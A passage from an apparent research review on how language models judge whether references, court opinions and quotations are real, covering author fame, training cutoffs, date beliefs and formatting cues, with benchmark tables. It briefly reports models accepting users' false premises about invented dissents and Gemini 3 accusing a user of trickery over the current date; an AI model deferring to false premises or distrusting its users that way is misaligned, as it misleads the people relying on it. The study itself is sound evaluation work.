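Dahl and colleagues also varied how prominent the cases were, using a score based on how often a case is cited and which decisions cite it. Errors fell sharply above the 90th percentile of prominence for every model except Llama 2. However, this result combines all their questions about Supreme Court cases, including who wrote the opinion and what it held, so it doesn't show that the models were more likely to accept a famous case as real.

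GPT-4 wrongly judged real Supreme Court cases to be nonexistent slightly more often than real district court cases, although the Supreme Court is far better known. One likely reason is that the Supreme Court sample was spread evenly over the years back to 1794, so it included many old cases that few people read. The court's prominence seems to have helped more with invented cases. GPT-3.5 accepted 97% of invented district court cases as real but 66% of invented Supreme Court cases, perhaps because it had learned the Supreme Court's real cases better.

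### Dissents that nobody wrote

Dahl and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to the problem of a real author with an invented document. They mention a widely reported case in which ChatGPT produced a dissent by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision on same-sex marriage, although she was in the majority and wrote no dissent. To test for this error systematically, they asked models about dissents by real judges in real cases where those judges hadn't dissented.

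GPT-4 accepted the false premise for 69% of the Supreme Court questions and 84% of the appeals court ones. For PaLM 2 the figures were 99% and 98%, and for GPT-3.5 they were 34% and 41%. Llama 2 almost never accepted it, but often because it answered that the real case or judge didn't exist. Dahl and colleagues counted those answers as successes because the model had rejected the false premise, but as judgements about existence they are false rejections.

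Supreme Court justices are much better known than appeals judges, yet three of the four models accepted fewer invented dissents from the justices. This is some evidence against a simple rule that a more famous author makes an invented document more believable, but it isn't strong, because the Supreme Court cases were also better known. The questions also assumed the dissent existed instead of asking whether it did, so the models may have been deferring to the user rather than to the judge's name.

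A model's preference for certain names is clearer when it has to supply the author. When asked who wrote a Supreme Court opinion, the four models were wrong 80–88% of the time, and they named a few justices far too often. Llama 2 favoured Joseph Story, who wrote the *Amistad* opinion. PaLM 2 favoured John McLean, who is better known for his dissents, so the overused names weren't always the most obvious.

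### Prominent authors on invented references

Invented references in published research show a similar skew towards well-known people. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers against scholarly databases. Until late 2022, a stable share of references failed to match because of parsing errors or missing database entries. Zhao and colleagues attribute the rise since then to language models. They estimate that the four collections they studied would add 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025.

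In arXiv papers, authors named on invented references were 22.2% less likely than authors on real references to match an existing researcher's profile, so models often invent the author along with the title. But the authors who did match a profile had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors on real references from the same field and month.

Given these results, a famous name is weak evidence that a reference is real. Suppose that 90% of authors on real references have a findable profile, and that the share for invented references is 22.2% lower, or 70%. If eminent researchers made up 10% of the findable authors in both groups, they would be 9% of all authors on real references and 7% on invented ones. By Bayes' rule, seeing an eminent name would then multiply the odds that a reference is real by 1.29, which raises a 50% probability to only 56%.

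The multiplier of 1.29 is a generous estimate, because the findable authors on invented references were more prominent on average than those on real ones. If eminent researchers made up 15% of the findable authors on invented references, the multiplier would fall to 0.86, and a famous name would be slight evidence against the reference being real. Zhao and colleagues report averages, not the share of eminent authors, so the true multiplier is unknown. It is at most 1.29 if eminent researchers are at least as common among the findable authors on invented references as among those on real ones.

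A model shouldn't distrust authors just because it doesn't recognize them, since they are usually ordinary researchers. Zhao and colleagues checked names against a database of researchers, which lists many people whom a model can't recall. An author with no profile anywhere, however, is a reason for suspicion.

The skew could arise because models prefer famous names when they write references, or because people check references with famous names less carefully and leave more of the invented ones in. Zhao and colleagues can't fully separate these explanations, since they saw only references that human authors had let through.

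However, there is evidence that models contribute to the preference for prominent work. Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, removed the citations from the introductions of 166 machine-learning papers and had GPT-4 suggest replacements. About 64% of its suggestions existed, and their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the works the papers had cited. The invented suggestions resembled the existing ones in features such as title length and year. Algaba and colleagues could count citations only for works that exist, but nobody had filtered the suggestions, so this preference came from the model.

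### Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen

Some names are frequent because models keep producing them. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, asked Claude, GPT and Gemini models for fictional experts, using 30 prompts of each type. When asked for one expert, Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, answered Elena Vasquez 66% of the time. When asked for two, it paired her with Marcus Chen 23% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash most often used Aris Thorne, up to 93% of the time, and GPT models tended to use Elara Voss.

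Such names have spread beyond fiction. Brzozowski and Chung found 460 web pages whose titles or search descriptions contained both Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, who appear as volcano experts, astronauts and podcast hosts. 404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* reports that Research Gold, a company that sold AI-generated medical research as human work, listed an Elena Vasquez as its founder.

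Brzozowski and Chung also searched Zenodo, CERN's open research repository, for two journals that don't exist under the titles given. They found 1,655 records presented as articles from these journals. Their listed publication years run from 2020 to 2023, but 99% of their DOIs, the permanent identifiers that scholarly indexes use, date from March and April 2026. Elena Vasquez is the most frequent author, with 77 papers, although the search didn't include her name.

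These records are hard to classify as real or invented. An upload with the stated title and author exists, so a model that calls the document real would be right if only those two fields had to match. But the journal, the date and apparently the author are fictional.

All this repetition could plausibly make the names look real to later models, because developers train new models on text from the web, and models recognise names that appear often in their training data. Zhong and colleagues found that highly cited papers appear more often in two open training corpora, and that models recall their authors better. If Elena Vasquez's name becomes familiar in the same way, a model might become more likely to accept a paper that carries it as real. Brzozowski told 404 Media that the names are already feeding back into models through training data, though his concern was that this would make it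 harder to tell which model had written a text.

There are also reasons to doubt that the effect is large. A few hundred pages is very little in a training corpus, and one of the two that Zhong and colleagues examined has 6.1 trillion tokens. As of May 2026, Semantic Scholar had indexed none of the 1,655 Zenodo records. The newer Claude models also use the name less, with Sonnet 4.6 giving it in 6% of answers. Brzozowski and Chung take this as a sign that Anthropic deliberately suppressed the name, but other changes in training could have had the same effect. Coverage such as 404 Media's also puts the name next to the statement that she doesn't exist, so a later model might learn to treat the name as a mark of fabrication.

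Brzozowski and Chung point out that there are real people called Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. A model that had learned to distrust those names could reject papers these people actually wrote.

Brzozowski and Chung studied where the names appear, not how models judge them. A test could attribute the same invented papers to Elena Vasquez and to an equally ordinary name that models don't overuse. If models trained after early 2026 accepted more of the Vasquez papers as real than earlier models did, while acceptance of the others stayed the same, the likely cause would be repetition of the name on the web.

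### When a famous name helps

Fame can also make a model more accurate. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested whether models tend to choose the better-known of two people. Each of their 2,925 questions names two similar scientists and gives a description that fits both except for one fact, which rules one of them out. For example, a description of a physicist who did not formulate special relativity rules out Albert Einstein and leaves Enrico Fermi. Hu and colleagues scored fame by the views, length and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia page.

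The models made fewer mistakes when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, in all eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. A simple preference for famous names would have led to more mistakes in those cases.

| Model and setting | Errors when the wrong scientist was more famous | Errors when the wrong scientist was not more famous |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 8.20% | 13.52% |
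| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 17.40% | 34.19% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 34.69% | 41.25% |

This is probably because models have learned more about famous people. To rule out Einstein, a model must have learned that he formulated special relativity, and every model has. Ruling out an obscure chemist may require a fact the model hasn't learned. Consistent with this, GPT-5.2 erred on 6% of questions when it correctly answered separate questions about the deciding facts, and on 37% when it got at least one of those separate questions wrong. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models' mistakes came from associations between people and particular awards, institutions or fields, not from a general bias towards famous people.

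This is good evidence against the idea that fame always misleads models, but the task differs from judging existence. Both scientists were real and one of them had to be the right answer, so the model never had to reject both. The description also contained a fact that ruled out the wrong one. An invented paper attributed to Einstein contains no such fact. To rule it out using memory alone, a model would need a nearly complete list of Einstein's publications, because a plausible title on relativity would fit everything else it has learned about him.

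Knowing about a famous author should help a model more when an invented reference contradicts something well known, for example by listing the wrong authors for a famous paper. An author's fame could therefore make false confirmations more or less likely, depending on whether the model knows a fact that conflicts with the reference.

*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) has some elements of a matched-pair test on authors' names because it varies author names and venue prestige in real and fabricated citations across 220,564 prompts. But it attaches the citations to claims and measures whether they make models hallucinate. Both real and fabricated citations caused hallucinations in all seven models, which shows that citations influence models but not that the models believed the cited works existed.

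### Quotations

A quotation has even fewer details to check than a paper, often just a sentence and a speaker, so the speaker's name could matter more.

Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, measured how well 11 models match real quotations to their authors. They built two sets of nearly 8,000 quotations each, balancing the authors' fame across groups defined by race and gender. When they asked directly who the author was, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were right about a quarter of the time, and several other models were right less than 10% of the time. In a separate analysis, accuracy rose steadily with the author's fame, measured by the number of Google results for the name.

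They also measured what they call suppression, where a model discusses a quotation without naming anyone. When asked to summarise a quotation's context, GPT-5.1 named no author for 47% of quotations by white men and 64% of those by Black women, though the two groups were equally famous by the study's measure. Something besides fame therefore affects whether a model connects a person with their words.

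The quotations were real and the models had to supply the names, so these results don't show whether a famous speaker makes an invented quotation more credible. The low accuracy does suggest how that could happen. A model that can't place most real quotations often won't remember the sentence when a user asks, "Did Alice Walker say this?" It would have to go by whether the sentence sounds like her, so it could accept a good imitation.

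In the legal experiments, older models readily produced such fakes. When Dahl and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a quotation from a Supreme Court case, it declined 69% of the time, and nearly all the quotations it gave were wrong. With three worked examples in the prompt, it declined only 15% of the time, and its quotations were still almost all wrong. Here too, the models were writing quotations rather than judging them.

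To test how the speaker affects a model's judgement, an experimenter could write new sentences and attribute each one once to a famous person and once to an obscure person in the same field. Half the sentences should imitate the famous person's style, to separate the effect of the name from the effect of how well the words fit it. The test would also need little-known real quotations from both kinds of speaker, because a model that has read many warnings about fake Einstein quotations might reject the invented ones just because of his name, and it would then reject his genuine ones too.

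## Publication dates, training cutoffs and dead authors

Most references give a year, and a model's training data ends at a cutoff date. Real papers published after that date are as unfamiliar to the model as invented ones.

Bayes' rule makes this precise. Suppose a model recalls a certain kind of real document with probability r, and never seems to recall an invented one. Then

odds of being real, given no recall = prior odds × (1 − r)

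Suppose a model starts with a 50% probability that a cited paper exists, then fails to recall it. If the paper is so famous that the model would recall it nine times out of ten, the probability falls to about 9%, which is a good reason to doubt it. If the paper is obscure and the model would recall it only two times out of ten, the probability falls only to 44%. If the paper was published after the training cutoff, the model couldn't recall it at all, so the probability stays at 50%. In that case, the model should say it can't tell whether the paper exists, unless something else in the reference provides evidence.

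A model that treats unfamiliarity as equally strong evidence against a paper's existence, whatever its publication date, will reject many new papers. Most of the models researchers have tested do roughly this.

### Real papers from 2024 and 2025

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) asked models to judge real and fabricated machine-learning references from their *HALLMARK* benchmark without looking them up. Nearly all the real papers in the main set date from 2021 to 2023. To test newer papers, the researchers added a supplement of 300 real papers from 2024 and 2025 and 148 fabricated entries made by altering real records. The table shows results for seven of the twelve models.

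| Model | Real papers wrongly flagged: 2021–23 / 2024–25 | Fabrications flagged: main set / supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14.6% / 76.3% | 61.4% / 93.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0% / 59.5% | 50.0% / 84.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 41.1% / 75.9% | 83.7% / 95.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 55.1% / 88.7% | 86.0% / 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0% / 25.0% | 47.6% / 62.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7% / 12.0% | 78.1% / 81.8% |
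| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.2% / 7.3% | 75.2% / 71.6% |

Eight of the twelve models wrongly flagged between 59.5% and 88.7% of the real recent papers. Only the two Claude models held steady.

The other models also caught more fabrications in the supplement, but mainly because they flagged more citations overall, including real ones. GPT-5.1's sensitivity (d′) fell only from about 1.2 to 1.0, while its bias against answering "real" (the criterion) rose from 0.38 to 1.22. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost more sensitivity, falling from 1.28 to 0.77, and its bias shifted from favouring "real" to disfavouring it. Kim and colleagues call the affected models' verdicts on recent papers near-random. The d′ values are better than that, possibly because 58 of the 148 fabrications had easily spotted faults, such as placeholder authors or a future date, and a model can catch some of these without remembering any papers.

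GPT-5.1, whose training data ends in September 2024, flagged 56.2% of the real papers from 2024 and 99.3% of those from 2025. It also flagged every fabrication dated 2025 that it judged, so its verdicts for that year barely distinguished real papers from fabricated ones.

GPT-5.4, with a cutoff 11 months later, flagged 28.0% of the real 2024 papers, not far above the 22.8% it flagged in the main set. It flagged 56.8% of the 2025 papers, even though some came from conferences held before its August 2025 cutoff. The model's knowledge seems to become sparse well before the official date.

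### Better calibration or memorised records

Kim and colleagues consider two explanations for the Claude models' steadiness. The models may be better calibrated, meaning that they don't treat unfamiliarity as evidence that a recent paper is fake, or they may have memorised the papers' records. The models' training cutoffs are among the latest in the group, and the real papers came from DBLP, a public computer-science bibliography that could easily be in the training data.

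The cutoff dates make memorisation quite plausible. Kim and colleagues infer that Sonnet 4.6's cutoff is no later than August 2025. But Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, note that Anthropic describes the model's knowledge as most reliable up to August 2025 and its training data as running to January 2026. Every real paper in the supplement could therefore have been in that data, in which case the supplement didn't test Sonnet on any papers past its training cutoff.

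A late cutoff isn't enough by itself, though. Qwen3-235B has a reported cutoff of June 2025, and it still flagged 80.9% of the real papers.

To separate the explanations, Kim and colleagues gave three models the titles and years of 150 real papers from 2024 and 2025 and asked for each paper's authors and venue. They counted a paper as recalled if the model's author list overlapped enough with the true one, then compared recall with the model's judgment of whether that paper existed.

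| Model | Papers recalled | Papers wrongly flagged | Accepted, if recalled | Accepted, if not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 92% | – | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 24% | 87% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29% | 13% | 91% | 84% |

Opus accepted 84% of the papers whose authors it couldn't name, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign of calibration rather than memory. The evidence is weaker for Sonnet, which accepted far more of the papers it recalled than of those it didn't recall, and answered "uncertain" for about a quarter of the unrecalled papers.

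However, naming the authors is a hard test of memory. Like GPT-4o in Zhong and colleagues' multiple-choice test, Opus may have recognised many papers whose authors it couldn't name unaided.

"Calibration" also overstates what Opus did. A calibrated model with no information about a paper would answer "uncertain", but Opus gave that answer for only 1% of the papers and mostly said "real". It wasn't purely lenient, since it caught 71.6% of the supplement's fabrications. However, a habit of accepting any unfamiliar paper whose details look consistent would produce the same results. That habit works well when the fabrications are altered records with visible faults, but would work badly on a well-made invention.

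Kim and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which comes from another developer and has a similarly late cutoff. It flagged 36% of the real papers in a sample from the supplement, compared with 29% for Sonnet and 93% for GPT-5.1. So the resistance isn't unique to Anthropic's models, but this test doesn't separate calibration from memory either, because nobody checked what DeepSeek recalled.

Sonnet's 29% in that test is well above the 12.0% in the main comparison, although the papers came from the same pool. Part of the difference comes from changes in the hosted models over time. When Kim and colleagues repeated their main test four months later with the same prompt and model name, Opus's false positive rate rose from 7.2% to 15.4%. The exact figures therefore mean little, but the large gap between GPT-5.1 and the Claude models appeared in every session that included both. Papers published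 after a model's release would be a better test, because the model can't have memorised them.

### Reminding a model of its cutoff

If models reject new papers because they don't account for their training cutoff, a reminder might help. Kim and colleagues added a note to the prompt saying that the model's training data has a cutoff, without giving the date. In the same note, they instructed the model to answer "uncertain" if the work might be more recent than the cutoff or if the model couldn't confidently recall it.

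| Model | Real recent papers wrongly flagged: without note / with note | "Uncertain" on supplement, with note | "Uncertain" on 2021–23 set, with note |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.9% / 0% | 94.4% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.9% / 0% | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.5% / 47.0% | 19.2% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.6% / 9.7% | 48.9% | 8.7% |

The false rejection rates cover only the entries on which a model still gave a verdict. GPT-5.1 and Qwen had rates of zero because they judged so few, about 25 of the 448 entries for GPT-5.1 and one for Qwen.

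"Uncertain" is often the honest answer for recent papers, but GPT-5.1 and Qwen also gave it for most of the older entries. They were arguably following the note's instruction to abstain whenever they couldn't recall a paper, since most papers are hard to recall. Sonnet came closest to the intended behaviour. It abstained on about half of the newer entries and few of the older ones, though a person would still have to look up those newer references. Gemini mostly answered as it had before.

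### Dates on references that models write

When a model writes a reference itself, a recent date is a strong sign that the reference is fake. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science and checked about 332,000 of them. Of the references dated 2000, 27.61% matched no real title, and this share rose steadily with the year to 98.75% for 2025.

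The cutoff explains the high end of this range. A model has memorised few or no papers from 2025, so it almost has to invent any reference it dates to that year. The models in this test came out between December 2024 and September 2025, so their training data can have covered little of 2025. Very new papers are also harder for checkers to match, which may slightly inflate the last figure. Xu and colleagues checked by hand 400 references that their software had marked invalid and found that it was wrong about eight, including three poorly indexed works.

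Models also get more bibliographic details wrong for real papers that are new. Rao and Callison-Burch gave three models web search and the title and first author of each paper, then asked for its full bibliographic record. The share of correct details was 27.7 percentage points lower for papers from 2025 and 2026 than for highly cited older ones.

A recent date is still no reason to doubt a reference that a person supplies. Scholars routinely cite new work, and most of the references they publish are real. Zhao and colleagues estimate that in August 2025 hallucinated references made up 0.39% of the references in new arXiv papers, 0.21% in bioRxiv and 1.91% in SSRN, the highest of the four collections they studied. Xu and colleagues confirmed 739 invalid citations among 2.2 million in papers from eight computer-science conferences, or about one in 3,000.

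Suppose that 0.39% of the references in a pile are invented, and that half of the invented ones carry the latest year, compared with a tenth of the real ones. These last two figures are hypothetical, and they make recency a strong cue, five times as common on fakes as on real references. Bayes' rule still gives

0.0039 × 0.5 ÷ (0.0039 × 0.5 + 0.9961 × 0.1) ≈ 1.9%

About 98% of the recent references in this pile would be real, while nearly 99% of the 2025 references in Xu and colleagues' experiment were invented. Treating recent references as fake works on a model's own output but would be wrong almost every time here. The model often can't tell which case it faces, because a user who pastes in a reference may have found it in a journal or got it from another chatbot.

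### What year a model takes it to be

Models may reject recent papers not only because the papers are unfamiliar, but also because the models misjudge the current date. If a model wrongly assumes that it is still 2024, it can validly infer that a paper dated 2026 cannot have been published yet.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured this assumption in two ways. They asked models directly what year it was. They also had models continue phrases such as "In 2019 there", and looked for the first year at which a present or future verb became more likely than "was" or "were". In models that had been through post-training, both methods gave a year within about one year of the end of the training data.

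A model can repeat the year it is given without matching its verb tenses to that year. Van Adrichem and colleagues prompted a small model, OLMo2-1B, with each year from 1900 to 2250 as the current year. After training with prompts of this kind, the model repeated the right year 94.6% of the time, but its tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. When the prompt gave the year as 2041, the model repeated 2041 but still switched from past to present tense at 2024. Results varied among larger models. Qwen3.5-27B always repeated the year it was given, and its tenses matched that year in 53.3% of cases, the best result among the models tested.

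Stating today's date in the prompt might therefore fix only part of the problem. A model that reasons explicitly about whether a date is possible would presumably use the year it can state, which a prompt can change. A vaguer sense that a 2026 paper is odd might persist because it depends on the other notion. This is a guess, since Van Adrichem and colleagues didn't test documents.

In some anecdotes, models reject the current date. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that Google's model, trained on data through 2024 and not yet connected to the internet, accused Andrej Karpathy of trickery when he told it the year. It accepted the date once it could search. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes what happened when the same model was asked to edit a nonfiction piece about recent events in AI. Its reasoning summary called the piece "a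 purely fictional scenario", apparently because of the 2025 date. This anecdote comes closest to a judgement about whether a document exists, though the model doubted the events in the piece rather than the piece itself.

A training cutoff doesn't explain every such mistake. Hours after a US raid captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, ChatGPT denied that it had happened. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web. So Why Don't They?* argues that the model's September 2024 cutoff can't be the whole explanation, because chatbots' answers about the raid weren't consistently out of date. In *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026), a model misjudged a genuine video partly because it failed to recognize 2024 as a leap year and treated 29 February as a date that didn't exist.

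HALLMARK offers weak evidence that the printed year itself affects a model's judgement. GPT-5.1 couldn't say who wrote any of the 150 recent papers in the recall test, yet it flagged 2025 papers far more often than 2024 ones. If the model was equally unfamiliar with papers from both years, the date must have made the difference. But familiarity could also explain the gap, since the model may have recognised some 2024 titles without recalling their authors. A tester could check by giving the same invented reference the year 2022 in one version and 2026 in the other, and asking about both with and without stating today's date. If stating the date closed most of the gap between the versions, the model had been mistaking the recent one for a work from the future.

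### Uneven cutoffs

A model's knowledge of events can also drop more than once, which a single cutoff date doesn't show. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates after which the answers got worse. Claude Sonnet 4 had two such dates, averaging 1.25 out of 2 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025 matches the second drop but doesn't reflect the first. Google's Gemma 3 27B also had an early drop in February 2023, followed by a much larger one in May 2024.

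In the formula above, r is lower for the middle period than for the early one. Failing to recall something from 2024 should therefore count for less than failing to recall something from 2021, even though both years fall before the cutoff. Coverage of papers could well be as uneven as coverage of news stories.

Models are also unreliable about their own cutoffs. Grok-4 gave November 2023, a year earlier than both its developer's date and the estimate from the news questions. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, while OpenAI states July 2024 and Pęzik and colleagues found the drop at September 2023. A prompt like Kim and colleagues' note relies on the model to judge whether a work might be too recent for it. A model that puts its cutoff two years too early would abstain on papers it could have judged, so stating the cutoff in the prompt would be safer.

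### Dead authors

An author's death also limits when a work could have been written, but publishers often release work posthumously. Ludwig Wittgenstein died in 1951, and his *Philosophical Investigations* appeared in 1953. Reissues and translations widen the gap, so a correct reference to the book's fourth edition gives the year 2009. Scientific papers, too, sometimes appear after one of their authors has died.

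Most references give only the year of publication, so a date after the author's death usually doesn't show that the document is fake. Wittgenstein died in 1951, but a volume of his letters published in 1960 could be real, although a letter he supposedly wrote that year must be fake. Judicial opinions are different, because courts normally issue them while the judge is still serving. Ruth Bader Ginsburg died in September 2020, so a dissent by her in a case decided in 2022 is almost certainly invented.

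No study appears to have tested directly whether an author's death changes a model's verdict on a document, and the effect could plausibly go either way. A model that treats the publication date as the date of writing might reject a genuine posthumous book because its author died before it was published. But a model is most likely to have learned an author's death date if the author is well known, and a well-known name may make a reference more believable. The model could also take an unfamiliar title by a famous writer to be a posthumous publication. If the model hasn't learned of the death, because the author was obscure or died after the cutoff, the death should have no effect.

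To measure the effect on invented works, a tester could attribute made-up titles to authors who died well before the cutoff, and date each title once shortly before the death and once shortly after. The two versions also differ in age, so the test needs a comparison group of equally famous authors from the same field who were alive in both years. The effect of death is then

(acceptance after − acceptance before, dead authors) − (acceptance after − acceptance before, living authors)

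If acceptance fell from 40% to 25% for the dead authors and from 40% to 35% for the living ones, death would account for 10 percentage points of the 15-point drop. The tester should also ask the model, in a separate question, when each author died, and analyse the authors whose death dates it knows separately from the rest.

Reissues make an unusually good test for real works, because the same book can have one correct reference from before the author's death and another from after it. Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, for instance, came out in English in 1922 and in a new translation in 1961, after his death. Reissued books by living authors would again serve as the comparison, since a model may recognize first editions more reliably.

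A last pair of prompts could test whether the model distinguishes writing from publishing. One would describe an invented essay as written nine years after its author's death, and the other would describe it as first published that year. The model should reject the first description, but the date alone is no reason to reject the second.

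## Plausible venues, titles and formatting

Kim and colleagues made most of the fabricated entries in HALLMARK by adding one kind of error to a real record, so the results indicate which errors models detect. Some entries have an invented conference, or placeholder authors such as "John Doe and Jane Smith". Others name a real conference where the paper didn't appear, or give another paper's author list. The table shows how often nine of the twelve models flagged each kind of error and how often they flagged real papers.

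| Model | Real papers | Invented venue | Placeholder authors | Wrong real venue | Another paper's authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.4% | 100% | 100% | 91.5% | 94.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.1% | 100% | 100% | 93.6% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 41.1% | 100% | 100% | 85.1% | 44.8% |
| Mistral Large | 25.0% | 97.4% | 92.7% | 68.9% | 34.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14.6% | 94.9% | 61.0% | 61.7% | 19.4% |
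| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0% | 57.1% | 80.5% | 42.2% | 10.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0% | 51.3% | 46.3% | 58.7% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 55.1% | 100% | 92.7% | 85.1% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.2% | 100% | 100% | 91.5% | 71.6% |

The Claude figures come from the later of two runs, in which both models flagged more references than before.

Most models caught nearly all the invented venues and placeholder authors, although Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half of each. A model can detect these errors from a single field, without any knowledge of the paper. John Doe is a common placeholder name, and machine learning has few enough major conferences that a model can probably memorize them all.

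Swapped author lists are much harder to detect. GPT-5.1 flagged 44.8% of them, but it also flagged 41.1% of real papers, so giving a paper the wrong authors hardly changed its verdict. For seven of the twelve models, the two rates were within five percentage points. Only the Claude models responded strongly to the swap, and GPT-5.4 responded to a lesser extent (43.3% against 22.8%). The substituted authors are real people in the same field, so nothing looks odd, and a model can notice the error only if it has learned who wrote that paper.

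Even Claude's success may depend on how well it remembers the papers. Kim and colleagues also tested models on journal articles that ChatGPT had cited in 2023, across the humanities and sciences. Twelve of the citations named the wrong authors for a real article. Sonnet caught two of the eleven on which it gave a verdict, and GPT-5.1 caught three of the twelve. The samples are tiny, and some of ChatGPT's errors may have been subtler than a complete swap of authors.

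Titles changed by a word or two were the other hard kind. GPT-5.1 flagged 57.7% of them and Qwen3-VL 71.2%, each about 16 points more than for real papers. But some of these changes are trivial, such as "self supervised" for "self-supervised" or a British spelling for an American one. If a reference counts as invented only when no document fits both its title and its authors, these references cite real papers with a small mistake, and a model that accepts them is arguably right.

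Models caught wrong venues more often than wrong authors, perhaps partly because Kim and colleagues changed the venue in these entries but not the DOI. For example, the DOIs of papers from CVPR, a computer vision conference, contain the letters "CVPR", so if an entry lists one of these papers under another conference, its DOI doesn't match its venue. Kim and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on features such as text lengths and the number of authors. It caught 46.8% of the entries that misdescribe a real paper's venue, version or author list, and wrongly flagged 4.5% of real papers.

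### The weight of the title

GPT-5.1 flagged 89.4% of references that combined real authors with an invented title, twice its rate for real titles with the wrong authors. An unfamiliar title seems to make the model suspicious even when the authors are real, and the model can miss wrong authors when the title is familiar. This suggests that recognising an author, as Claude recognised Karpathy, often isn't enough for a model to accept a reference. However, Kim and colleagues didn't choose these authors for their fame, and a very famous name might have more influence.

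They also removed one field at a time from a sample of 150 references, 69 of them real. Without titles, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 50.0% of the real papers, up from 14.5% with all fields present. Without authors it flagged 33.3%, and without venues 10.1%. DeepSeek-V3.2 already flagged 81.2% of the real papers, and this rose to 94.0% without titles but only 82.6% without venues. A reference with no title is clearly incomplete, which could explain some of the increase. But a reference with no venue is incomplete too, and removing venues changed neither model's rate much, so the name of a real conference apparently did little to make either model accept a reference.

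These results show what models notice when they are told what to check. The prompt asked whether the title was plausible, whether the authors were real researchers in the field, whether the venue was real, whether the year made sense and whether the DOI was properly formatted. It also defined fourteen kinds of error. When Kim and colleagues deleted those definitions, Sonnet's detection rate on the sample fell from 90.9% to 74.4%, with little change in its false positives. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged fewer references, whether genuine or not, so their ability to tell the two apart (d′) barely changed. A user who just asks "Is this paper real?" gives a model even less guidance than the shortened prompt did.

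### A fabricated reference, field by field

Fabrications that models write on their own rarely contain a John Doe. For *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, researchers had four models write 17,443 references and found four recurring patterns among the bad ones. This made-up reference combines all four:

Marinov, Zimmermann and Bell (2016), "An Empirical Investigation of Test Flakiness", *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering*, with a DOI that begins 10.1109/TSE.2016.

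The journal is real and publishes work on this subject, but it never published this paper, a pattern called "venue laundering" in the study. A model that checks whether the journal exists will correctly find that it does. To detect the fabrication from the journal name, the model would need information about what the journal published in 2016.

The surnames belong to real software-engineering researchers, but they never wrote such a paper together. The study's term for this is "author bricolage". Checking each author separately would again reveal no problem.

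The fake DOI starts like the journal's real DOIs from that year. The remaining digits are essentially arbitrary, and DOIs have no check digit to expose a wrong one, so only a lookup or a memory of the exact number can show that it is fake. Models in the study sometimes wrote invalid DOIs of this kind, but they often left the DOI out when the prompt told them not to claim access to memorised training documents. HALLMARK's fake DOIs are easier to spot because they use prefixes that no publisher has, such as 10.9999, and GPT-5.1 caught all of them.

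The invented title resembles "An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests", a real 2014 conference paper about software tests that pass or fail unpredictably. The study calls this "title drift". A model with a vague memory of the real paper may mistake the invented title for the real one, especially since Marinov co-wrote the real paper.

Neat formatting doesn't show that a reference is real either, because a model can evidently follow a prompt's instructions without knowing any real papers that fit them. When the prompt asked for papers from a recent range of years, the share of GPT-4o's references that the researchers could confirm fell from 23.5% to 1.9%. The model still supplied five well-formed references per answer, and only 0.1% fell outside the requested years.

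The study doesn't report how common each pattern is. Kim and colleagues sorted 72 fabricated references that earlier audits had found, mostly in published papers. Forty were complete inventions, five had slightly altered titles and three had swapped authors. Real-world fabrications also tend to have several faults at once. In HALLMARK's public sets, 79% of them did, compared with 13% of the records that Kim and colleagues altered. Sonnet caught 95.2% of references with several faults and 87.7% of those with one. So the errors that models miss most often seem fairly uncommon in practice, though auditors may also overlook them more often.

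### Why plausibility is a poor test

When a model invents a reference, it writes text to which it assigns a high probability. If it then judges the reference by how likely it looks, it will tend to accept the fabrication.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible invented references on a topic, of which a model finds 10 convincing and 990 unconvincing. As a judge, it accepts only the convincing ones, so it would wrongly accept 1% of invented references picked at random. As a writer, though, it is 100 times as likely to produce any given convincing reference as any given unconvincing one. The convincing ones then make up

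10 × 100 ÷ (10 × 100 + 990 × 1) ≈ 50%

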